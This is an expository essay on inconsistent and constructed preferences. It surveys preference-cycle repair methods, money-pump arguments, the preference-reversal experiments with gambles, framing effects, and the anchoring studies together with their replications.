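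Johnson, Häubl and Keinan tested the theory by asking buyers and sellers to list their thoughts as they set a price. They scored each list by subtracting the median position of the reasons that raised the value from the median position of the reasons that lowered it, then doubling the difference and dividing by the number of reasons. Listing two reasons for having the object and then two against gives a score of 1, and the reverse order gives −1. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. This alone does not show that order affects the price, since people who already value an object may think of its good points first. But when the researchers told people to list their reasons in the opposite of the usual order for their role, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank or disappeared.

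Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, found the same thing in decisions about waiting. People are more impatient when deciding whether to delay a reward than when deciding whether to bring a later one forward. Listing reasons in the usual order for each decision reproduced that difference, and reversing the order eliminated it.

These results are good evidence that people assemble some prices and choices from memory, but they leave room for a kind of latent preference. One could say that the accountant's real preference is whatever she would conclude if she recalled all her reasons at once. That gives an answer if she has six reasons on one side and two on the other, but if she has four on each side, there is no preference to recover. Query theory also treats her reasons as fixed while she thinks, whereas in the constraint-satisfaction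 network, a model of assembly, her ratings of pay and commuting shift as she leans towards one job.

### Repairing a cycle

Whichever model is right, someone who wants to use inconsistent answers has to turn them into one ranking, and this can be treated as a computation. Suppose the accountant now has the bank's offer as well and says how strongly she prefers one job to another in each pair. The county (A) beats the firm (B) by 3, the firm beats the bank (C) by 2, and the bank beats the county by 1. There are six ways to rank three jobs:

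| Order, best first | Answers reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 5 |

A minimal-edit repair changes as few answers as possible. If every answer counts equally, three orders tie, each with a different job at the top. If answers are weighted by strength, the smallest repair reverses only the weakest one, the slight preference for the bank over the county, and gives the order A, B, C.

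Another method, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, gives each option a score so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to the stated strengths. For scores a, b and c that add up to zero, it minimizes

(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)²

When every pair has been compared once, an option's score is the sum of its winning margins minus the sum of its losing margins, divided by the number of options. The county gets (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3, the firm (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and the bank (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The county comes first again, but the firm and the bank now tie, although the accountant preferred the firm to the bank by 2.

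The scores are off by 2 on each of her answers. The squares of her answers add up to 14 and the squares of the errors to 12, so about 86% of the variation in her answers is cyclic and no ranking can account for it. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting this remainder with the scores, because a large one means that the data may not support any reasonable ranking. *Friend-Based Ranking in Practice* (2021) illustrates the extreme case, in which each option beats the next by the same amount all the way around the cycle and every score is zero.

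Each repair makes sense on some view of what went wrong. If the accountant has latent values, and her errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every pair, least squares gives the best estimate of those values. If she is more likely to get the direction wrong when her preference is slight, it makes sense to reverse the weakest answer. But Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles need not be errors, and that a single person who uses several criteria can produce one. Guala's car buyer did this. We can't tell from the accountant's three answers which of these descriptions is true of her, so we can't tell which repair is right.

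Haret and Wallner make a similar point about films in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*. A streaming service has recorded that a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy more than the arthouse film. Two revised orders are equally close to the old one: comedy, arthouse, biopic; and biopic, comedy, arthouse. To pick one, the service has to treat one of the user's earlier comparisons as firmer than the other, so it needs, in effect, a ranking of the comparisons themselves.

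Some inconsistent answers do have a single closest repair. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav gives an example with four options in which every answer fits the order A, B, C, D except that D is preferred to A. Reversing that answer is the only one-step repair. More often, two or more repairs are tied for closest. According to *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the average number of closest repairs across all possible patterns of preferences is 2.6 for three options and 9.4 for five. Those averages include patterns with many missing comparisons and count each pattern as equally likely, so they are not estimates for real people. The closest repair can also overturn part of a ranking that was already consistent.

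Which ranking counts as closest also depends on how distance is measured. In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) compare swapping the top two options in a ranking of five with swapping the bottom two. Each swap reverses one pair, but the first changes what the person would choose from eight of the possible menus, and the second changes the choice from only one. Nishimura and Ok use their choice-based measure to fill gaps in preferences rather than to break cycles. For someone who cannot compare any two options, the nearest complete ranking makes all options equal. This treats the person as indifferent, though Raz and Chang distinguish indifference from being unable to compare.

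Economists often measure inconsistency in money. Suppose a shopper spends $100 on basket X when basket Y would have cost $97, and on another day, at different prices, spends $100 on Y when X would have cost $94. Each purchase implies that she prefers what she bought. If both budgets were just over 3% smaller, Y would have been out of reach on the first day and the contradiction would disappear, so she scores 0.97 on the economists' index. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, computed such scores for 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three securities that each paid out in a different event. Only 20 were perfectly consistent, but at least 68% scored above 0.9, so most were fairly close to having some consistent ranking. The index does not show which of the conflicting purchases, if any, was a mistake.

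### Why remove a cycle at all?

The usual argument for removing cycles is that they can cost money. In the example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms. She ends up with the slice she started with and a penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump. It is an argument for having a consistent order but not for any particular one, since any of the six possible orders of the three toppings would prevent the loss.

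The argument is weaker against gaps in preferences. If the accountant has no preference between the county job and either of the firm's offers, she might trade the $68,500 offer for the county job, then trade that for the $68,000 offer, and end up $500 worse off. She can avoid this without forming the missing preferences if she remembers the offers she has given up and refuses to swap into anything worse than one of them.

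The researcher Katja Grace questions whether the argument gives even the pizza eater a reason to change. Each swap was an improvement by the eater's own preferences, and the lost penny paid for one of them. Grace asks why the eater should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements. She adds that a small inconsistency can spread. A person who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, can trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either trade. If she applies both rates everywhere, she is implicitly indifferent between almost any two combinations of apples and money, and she could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

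Grace concedes that slightly incoherent people do not seem to regard everything as equally good, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. This is probably because most of their preferences are not part of the cycle. A person who firmly prefers more money to less has a reason to change something so that she stops paying for nothing, whatever she thinks about mushrooms. But Grace's objection still holds against any claim that the cycle itself determines what she should change.

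It is also hard to show that a repair preserves the preferences a person had before. That requires an account of what an inconsistent person prefers that doesn't already assume one of the repairs. One candidate is to keep as many answers as possible and another is to keep the strongest, but they can give different results. In 2018 Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter in general, because any action can be explained by either a preference for it or a bias. The accountant's own verdict is also of limited help. If her friend points out the cycle and she decides that the bank is not better than the county after all, she may have corrected a mistake or made a new choice, and her three earlier answers would be the same in either case.

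## Experiments that ask for the same preference in different ways

If the accountant's choice of job contradicts the equalizing salary she names, her friend has found the contradiction by luck. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic worked out how to produce such contradictions on purpose. In 1968 they had noticed that people choose between gambles mostly by the chances of winning and losing, but price them mostly by the amounts of money, so it should be possible to design pairs of gambles that many people would rank one way when choosing and the other way when pricing. They found this pattern among college students in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), then repeated the experiment with people who gambled their own money.

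### Bets in a Las Vegas casino

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino, which a professional dealer ran with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Players could choose chips worth anything from 5 cents to $5, though nobody went above 25 cents. Over ten weeks 44 people completed 53 games, among them a sheep rancher, an Air Force pilot and seven people who worked as dealers in the city. One pair of bets was:

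| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 | 12 chips | 1/12 | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 | 79 chips | 10/12 | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average:

Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9

Players first chose which bet of each pair to play. Later they saw each bet on its own and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. The dealer then spun the wheel to get a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise the player had to play it. Under this rule, players can lose out by overstating or understating what a bet is worth to them. A player who values a bet at 9 chips but asks for 12 will miss offers of 10 and 11 that she would have gladly taken, and if she asks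 for 6, she may have to sell for 7.

According to Slovic, players chose the two bets in the table about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Across all ten pairs of favourable bets, that figure was 81%. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, occurred in only 10% of the cases where it was possible. Careless answers alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

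Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. To test this, they included ten pairs of losing bets that mirrored the favourable ones. A player who starts from the large possible loss on a long shot should price it too low, which would reverse the pattern seen with favourable bets. The predicted contradiction occurred in 76% of cases, against 20% for the opposite one. This is useful evidence because haggling, or a wish to play as many bets as possible, would raise prices and work against the prediction. The test is less clean than the one with favourable bets, however, since the researchers left out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly because the player had given one losing bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

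### Economists try to remove the effect

David Grether and Charles Plott, the economist who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, saw that if the psychologists were right, people might not be maximizing anything even in very simple choices. Their *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

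Grether and Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws that would make earlier findings of preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, irrelevant to economics. They used special incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, and let people say they were indifferent. They also tested whether people were bargaining over prices out of habit. One item on the list was that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly, so economists ran the new study. Participants still showed preference reversals.

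Two studies in 1982 gave participants stronger financial incentives to avoid preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the face value of the payoffs and made the two bets in a pair differ in average value, so that a mistake would cost more. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common in Reilly's study, but according to Slovic, both studies still found many. Reversals eventually disappeared, but only in repeated markets with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

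### Locating the inconsistency

A reversal can come about in two quite different ways. Write S for the safer bet, L for the long shot, and C(S) and C(L) for the prices a person puts on them. She chooses S over L, but C(L) is higher than C(S). If procedure invariance holds, she is indifferent between each bet and its price, so her preferences go round in a circle:

S ≻ L ∼ C(L) ≻ C(S) ∼ S

Either her preferences really are intransitive or at least one of her prices does not match what she would choose. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart by adding a sum of cash that falls between the two prices. Suppose a player chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 15. The experimenter also asks her to choose between each bet and 11 chips for certain. There are four possible results:

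| Long shot or 11 chips? | Safer bet or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11 chips | Her choices form a cycle |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She underpriced the safer bet |
| 11 chips | Safer bet | She did both |

In the first row, her choices agree with her prices but are intransitive. In the second, she says the long shot is worth 15 chips and then gives it up for 11. About 10% of the reversals in the experiment fitted the first row, and the other 90% broke procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total. These results counted against the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had developed in the early 1980s, which explained reversals by allowing preferences to be intransitive.

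Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, point out that the diagnosis works only when the cash offered falls between a person's two stated prices, so it discarded just under half of the reversals between bets. It also has no category for someone who overprices both options. In their example about delayed payments, a woman prefers a sooner payment to a later one, but her choices against cash imply that the sooner one is worth £875 to her and the later one £925. Asked for prices, she says £1,150 and £1,250. If the experimenter offers £1,200, she takes the cash over either payment, and the method records only that she overpriced the later one. An offer of £900 would have revealed a cycle, because she would have chosen the later payment over the cash and the cash over the sooner payment.

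Asking each question only once creates another difficulty, because noise can look like a systematic cycle. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people choosing between a long shot and a safer bet. On average, they like the two bets equally and value both at the same amount of cash, but their answers about the long shot are noisier. If offered slightly more cash than that amount, they would still take the long shot 27% of the time and the safer bet only 7%. The usual cycle (safer bet over long shot, long shot over cash, cash over safer bet) then has a probability of about 13% (0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93), and the opposite cycle about 3% (0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73). A researcher who saw 13 people show the usual cycle and 3 show the opposite one might conclude that their preferences were intransitive, although the underlying values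 are consistent.

To separate noise from real inconsistency, Loomes and Pogrebna asked 184 people to choose between two bets eight times and between each bet and various sums of cash four times. The researchers could then estimate the amount of cash at which each person would take the bet half the time. Participants also stated the value of each bet four times by moving a slider, which always started at zero. The instructions did not mention buying or selling.

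| | Long shot | Safer bet |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 25% chance of £50 | 80% chance of £12 |
| Average payoff | £12.50 | £9.60 |
| Average value implied by choices | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Average stated value | £18.32 | £8.87 |

When the researchers used the values implied by choices, only 12 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite, compared with 117 and one when they used stated values. Noise and intransitivity therefore explain little of the effect for these bets. The main conclusion from 1990 still holds, although people slightly overpriced the safer bet rather than underpricing it.

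Delayed payments gave a different result. Li and Loomes used a similar design with a hypothetical choice between £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years. Among the 102 people they analysed, stated values produced 47 reversals in the usual direction and one in the other. Values implied by choices still produced 38 in the usual direction and two in the other. Many people therefore had cyclic preferences even after the researchers allowed for noise.

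### Weights that depend on the question

Tversky, Slovic and their colleagues explained the overpricing of long shots by scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is measured in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so people setting a price focus more on the prize and less on the odds. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. Slovic describes a test with six pairs of bets. Three offered cash, and the other three offered prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. The reversal rate was 41% for the cash bets and 24% for the others.

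Schkade and Johnson (1989) used a computer program to record how long participants viewed each piece of information. Those who produced preference reversals spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not showed little difference. Because this is a correlation, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel tracked people's eyes in an experiment that varied whether the evaluation task used money (*Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, 2021). Changing the task produced a significant shift in attention.

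Compatibility probably isn't the whole explanation, since nearly a quarter of the answers still reversed when the prizes weren't cash. Uncertainty may also contribute. Someone who is unsure what a 25% chance of £50 is worth can name any sum up to £50 without being obviously wrong, but only up to £12 for the safer bet. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that this difference in range could produce the usual pattern by itself, and Loomes and Pogrebna cite a later experiment that gives the idea some support.

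Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed a broader account in 1988, starting with an experiment in which people adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they were equally good. In a later session, the same people chose between the options. If the options were equally good, people should have picked each about equally often, but they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important feature. The researchers called this the prominence effect, meaning that the most important feature counts for more when people choose than when they match.

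Their best-known example concerns road safety in Israel, where about 600 people were dying in traffic accidents each year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% favoured X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. If someone said that X would have to cost $40 million to be as good as Y, the researchers inferred that she would choose Y when X cost $55 million. Only 4% of the answers implied a choice of X. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment did not show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would have favoured X when choosing and Y when filling in the missing number.

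The idea behind the explanation, contingent weighting, is that the weight of each feature depends on the type of response. A simple version for the road programmes is

V_r = α_r × (lives saved) − (cost in millions of dollars)

where r is the response, either choosing or matching, and α_r is how many millions of dollars a life is worth in that task. Programme X saves 100 lives and Y saves 30. X is therefore better when 100α − 55 is more than 30α − 12, which means when α is above about 0.61. Suppose α is 0.8 when someone chooses and 0.4 when she matches. In the choice, X scores 25 and Y scores 12, so she picks X. In the matching task, Y scores 0, and X also scores 0 if its cost is $40 million, so she fills in 40 and seems to prefer Y. Bets fit the same scheme, with a greater weight on the prize when people set prices and a greater weight on the chance of winning when they choose.

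Tversky and his colleagues thought the weights differ because the two tasks call for different kinds of reasoning. When choosing, a person can take the option that is better on the most important feature, which is easy to defend with a reason like "it saves more lives." When matching, she has to work out how much of one thing is worth how much of another. The same contrast appears when people compare cleaner air with a better computer.

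### What a reversal rules out

Someone who ranks two options one way when choosing and the opposite way when pricing could still have a single ranking, but at least one of the methods must then distort it. Suppose a player in Las Vegas values the safer bet at 10 chips and the long shot at 8, and chooses accordingly, but adds a tenth of the possible prize whenever she states a price. She will price the safer bet, which can win 12 chips, at 11.2 and the long shot, which can win 79, at 15.9. Her preference never changes, and anyone who knew about the bias could correct for it.

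In their original account of preference reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information often leads people to use strategies that do an injustice to their "underlying system of values". Slovic later treated the same reversals as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer.

The contingent-weighting formula does not decide between these interpretations. Someone who believes in latent preferences can say that a person has a true value of α and that each task adds a distortion:

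α_r = α_true + distortion_r

In the road example, α was 0.8 for choosing and 0.4 for matching. Several explanations fit her answers equally well. The true value could be 0.8, with only matching biased, or 0.4, with only choosing biased. It could also be 0.6, in which case both tasks are biased in opposite directions and she very slightly prefers Y. Or there may be no true value, and she arrives at a different trade-off in each task.

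Still, some results make particular versions of the latent view less plausible. If the same values lay behind choices and stated prices, people whose choices implied a high value for the long shot should also have stated a high price for it. Loomes and Pogrebna found a rank correlation of only 0.17, where 1 means that the two methods put people in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the safer bet it was 0.31. Random error can weaken a correlation, but the stated prices were far from random, since people who put a high price on one long shot also put a high price on another, with a correlation of 0.92. Each person seems to have a stable way of pricing long shots that has little to do with how she chooses between a long shot and cash. A defender of latent preferences could reply that the prize raises some people's prices much more than others'. That may be true, but then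 the differences between people's prices mostly reflect differences in bias, and the prices are very weak evidence of what anyone values.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that at least one of the answers is a mistake. Of the 184 participants, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12 but all eight times chose the safer bet, which could never pay more than £12. If someone's price of £15 were right, she would be giving up something worth £15 to her for £12 at most. Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so she has reason to reject one of her answers whether or not she had a ranking of the bets beforehand. Her choices were so consistent that the price seems the obvious answer to reject, but she could also have constructed the same choice each time with one rule, such as taking the bet more likely to pay something.

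Choice is not always the more trustworthy method. In Li and Loomes, people's stated values for delayed payments imply that they discount the future at about 11% a year for the later payment and 18% for the sooner one, while their choices imply rates of 23% and 49%. Li and Loomes suggest that the rates from stated values may be closer to those found in much economic activity, in which case people undervalue both payments when they choose. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which of their methods reveals "true" preference. This seems right, but not knowing is a practical problem for the latent view, because correcting for a bias requires knowing which answer is biased.

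### Descriptions that carry information

Description invariance also fails, because people's choices can change with the frame, which is the way a problem describes the same outcomes. In the best-known problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options are the same, but only 22% chose the certain one. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) attributes this to a general tendency to avoid risk when outcomes look like gains and to seek it when they look like losses.

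The two versions are not quite equivalent, because the certain option mentions only the people who are saved in one and only the people who die in the other. DeKay and Dou argued in 2024 that such mismatches explain part of the effect. In a replication and extension of that work, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) found that framing still matters when the descriptions are complete and matched. But DeKay notes that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how completely the options are described, so a result from one wording may not carry over to another.

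McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, question whether such shifts are irrational. The usual tests of consistency assume that the context of a choice contains no relevant information. But participants in experiments often face unfamiliar or even fictitious options, so it can be reasonable for them to look for clues in the wording or in the set of options. McKenzie and colleagues argue that many apparent biases come from this sensitivity to context. A shift in preference is coherent if it follows from a reasonable change in belief.

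The accountant could learn something from whether the firm describes its renewal rate by contracts renewed or by contracts lapsed. Suppose that managers who expect renewals to get worse mention lapses 60% of the time, while managers who expect no change do so 20% of the time. If she initially thinks the two kinds of manager are equally common, hearing about lapses should raise her estimate of the chance that renewals will get worse from 50% to 75%, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Hearing about renewals should lower it to 33%. She would then have a good reason to like the job less under one description than under the other, even though both give the same figure. The set of options can also carry information. For example, a shopper who knows nothing about tents may reasonably guess that a mid-priced one in a shop's range suits most campers.

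If wording affects the accountant only by changing what she believes, the effect should disappear once she has reliable information about the firm's plans. It should also shrink if she hears both descriptions from the same manager. If the effect persists after both changes, it is harder to defend as a reasonable inference.

The information reply does not apply easily to the bets in Las Vegas, where players saw all the chances and payoffs and learned nothing new about either from being asked for a selling price. It may apply better to the road programmes. Programme Y costs $12 million and saves 30 lives, or $400,000 a life. Someone with no idea what a government should pay to prevent a death could take that as the going rate and fill in $40 million for the 100 lives that X saves. The researchers would infer that she prefers Y, though she may only have applied the one rate she was given.

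McKenzie and colleagues think that people must construct their preferences at least some of the time, and that the important question is whether they do it reasonably. But their argument makes a framing effect weaker evidence that what someone values has changed, because the wording may have changed only their beliefs.

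## Experiments with arbitrary starting numbers

A question's wording may shift answers by giving people information, so one way to test for fixed values is to show people something that gives them none, such as a random number. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it stopped at. They then asked for the actual percentage. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the starting number an anchor. Anchoring would matter more here if it could change how much a bottle of wine was worth to people, and not only their estimate of a fact they didn't know.

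### Prices from social security digits

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran such an experiment with 55 students at the first meeting of an MBA course. The students saw six products without their prices, which averaged about $70 in shops. They turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. Then they stated the most they would pay for each. Each student had a chance of actually buying one product, under a random-price rule like the one in the Las Vegas casino, so it made sense to answer honestly.

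| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 |

Each fifth contains only about 11 people, so the ratios are rough, but the correlation between number and price was significant for every product.

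The students' rankings of similar products were much steadier. More than 95% priced the keyboard above the trackball, and the higher-rated wine above the other. They knew which wine had the better rating, so they needed little self-knowledge to rank the wines. They seemed to lack a fixed rate of exchange between the products and money. That rate is also a matter of preference, since it determines whether someone would rather have a bottle of wine or $20.

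### Payment for unpleasant sounds

The students may have been guessing what the products cost in shops. To rule this out, Ariely and his coauthors used a high-pitched scream played over headphones, which has no shop price and which people can sample before they value it. They divided 132 people, mostly students, into three groups. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen to the sound again for 10 cents, asked another the same question with 50 cents, and did not ask the third. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. People who had started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had started with 10, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds. Yet both groups asked for sensibly more as the sound got longer, with overall averages of 28, 49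 and 66 cents.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number moves a person's first valuation, and the person then keeps later valuations in a sensible relation to it. In another experiment, 90 students made an anchor from three digits of their social security number, then said how much they would want to be paid to listen to sounds of 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those who started with the shortest sound asked $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the longest. Those who started with the longest asked $5.16 for it and $2.01 for the shortest. Students thus asked about $2 more for the 600-second sound when it came last, apparently because they chose a first price without much regard to length and then adjusted it for the other sounds.

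The first number also continued to affect how much people asked for after they had considered others. When 44 students heard three different sounds, half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound everyone had seen all three amounts, but those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who began with 90 asked for 63. If people had been treating the numbers as information, the order should not have mattered.

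The effect also appeared when no money was involved. People who first considered one minute of the sound as the alternative to a drink of Gatorade and vinegar would later put up with 82 seconds of it, on average, to avoid the drink. Those who first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. But the anchor did not change where people ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. People may have made their answers consistent only across quite similar questions.

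### A demand curve without a fixed value

Suppose a shopper has no settled value for wine. If she happens to see a low number first, she settles on $12 for her first bottle of the month and $3 less for each further bottle, up to four. If she sees a high number, she settles on $36 and takes off $9 each time. She buys every bottle that is worth at least its price to her:

| Price per bottle | Bottles bought after the low number | Bottles bought after the high number |
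|---|---|---|
| $5 | 3 | 4 |
| $10 | 1 | 3 |
| $20 | 0 | 2 |
| $30 | 0 | 1 |

She buys less as the price rises in both cases, as economic theory predicts. If thousands of shoppers started from different numbers, their total purchases would fall smoothly as the price rose. An economist who saw only the purchases could draw a normal demand curve but couldn't tell that the level of each shopper's values was arbitrary. Gary Becker made a similar point in 1962, observing that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would also produce a downward-sloping curve.

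The same reasoning applies to transitivity. A person who remembers her earlier choices and keeps later ones consistent with them will never choose in a cycle, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

### Paying or being paid

In Mark Twain's novel, Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay him for the chance to whitewash a fence. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked whether people can be similarly unsure if an experience is good or bad. They told 146 Berkeley undergraduates that their professor would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to know where and when it was, compared with 8% of those asked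 about being paid.

Asking students whether they would pay may suggest that the reading is worth paying for, so in a later version at MIT, the professor read a sample aloud and every form showed both questions. Students answered one or the other depending on whether the last digit of their social security number was odd or even. Of the 35 who considered paying, 49% would have attended for free, compared with 9% of the 46 who considered being paid. These percentages represent only about 17 and four people, so the estimate is imprecise, and the study does not seem to have been closely replicated. On average, students in both groups also had to be paid to attend ($1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other), so the question changed whether students wanted payment only for a minority. The digit itself, which set the amount of money in the question, made no difference.

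### Repeating the experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (willingness to pay and willingness to accept). In three experiments with 78 or 79 people each, students copied down a number drawn at random by a computer and then priced six goods, including a cordless keyboard, chocolates and a calculator. The 18 correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, while the original correlations were all between 0.32 and 0.52. Only two of the 18 were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a fourth experiment, 108 people priced simple lotteries, and no correlation was above 0.08.

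The setting may explain some of the difference, since these experiments took place in a laboratory rather than a classroom. The source of the number may matter more. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a third of participants in a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson thought an anchor based on their social security number was informative.

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it as clear as they could to participants that the starting price was random. Each of 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then stated their lowest selling price. Those who rolled high prices asked for €6.07 on average, and those who rolled low prices asked for €5.79. Each extra euro in the starting price raised the selling price by an estimated 2 cents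 (95% confidence interval −10 to 14 cents). In the original study, the price of the average wine rose by roughly 24 cents for each extra dollar in the starting number.

In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List published a replication of the experiment with unpleasant sounds. The table compares its result with those of the other experiments, mostly using figures that Ioannidis and colleagues compiled. The ratio is the average price after high numbers divided by the average price after low ones.

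| Year | What people priced | Source of the number | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Consumer products | Social security digits | 55 | 1.71 |
| 2003 | Sounds | Social security digits | 90 | 1.62 |
| 2003 | Sounds | Experimenters | 132 | 1.50 |
| 2014 | Sounds | Experimenters | 116 | 1.29 |
| 2012 | Consumer products, selling | Computer draw | 158 | 1.00 |
| 2012 | Consumer products, buying | Computer draw | 78 | 0.99 |
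| 2012 | Lotteries | Computer draw | 108 | 0.96 |
| 2020 | Wine | Die | 316 | 1.05 |

The 2014 result does not clearly refute the original finding. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, but if the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.59, which is compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, a brain-recording study that also used annoying sounds, found a significant effect with randomly drawn numbers. This effect was smaller than the original one and larger than the one from 2014.

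Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to conflict on whether random numbers affect the prices people give. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of valuation and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, with smaller effects in more recent work. The correlation was 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the good, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid, and 0.21 for random ones. A correlation of 0.21 is clearly above zero, but it means that the number accounts for only about 4% of the variation in prices. Ioannidis and his coauthors pooled 19 studies with real payments and found no effect when the number was plainly random.

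The disagreement is probably mostly about what counts as random. Li and colleagues include social security digits, while the Amsterdam researchers treat them as questionable because people may take them for a hint. The plainly random group contains only the 2012 and 2020 experiments in the table, with about 660 people in all. These experiments are fairly good evidence that any effect on familiar goods is very small. There is much less evidence on unfamiliar goods, because it comes only from the lotteries, which Fudenberg and his coauthors regard as familiar too. When people could take the number for a hint, the effect was larger for unfamiliar goods than for familiar ones.

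It is also unclear whether real money removes the effect. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that it does. But Li and his coauthors found no clear difference between studies with and without financial incentives, and the MBA students in 2003 showed the effect even though they could end up buying something.

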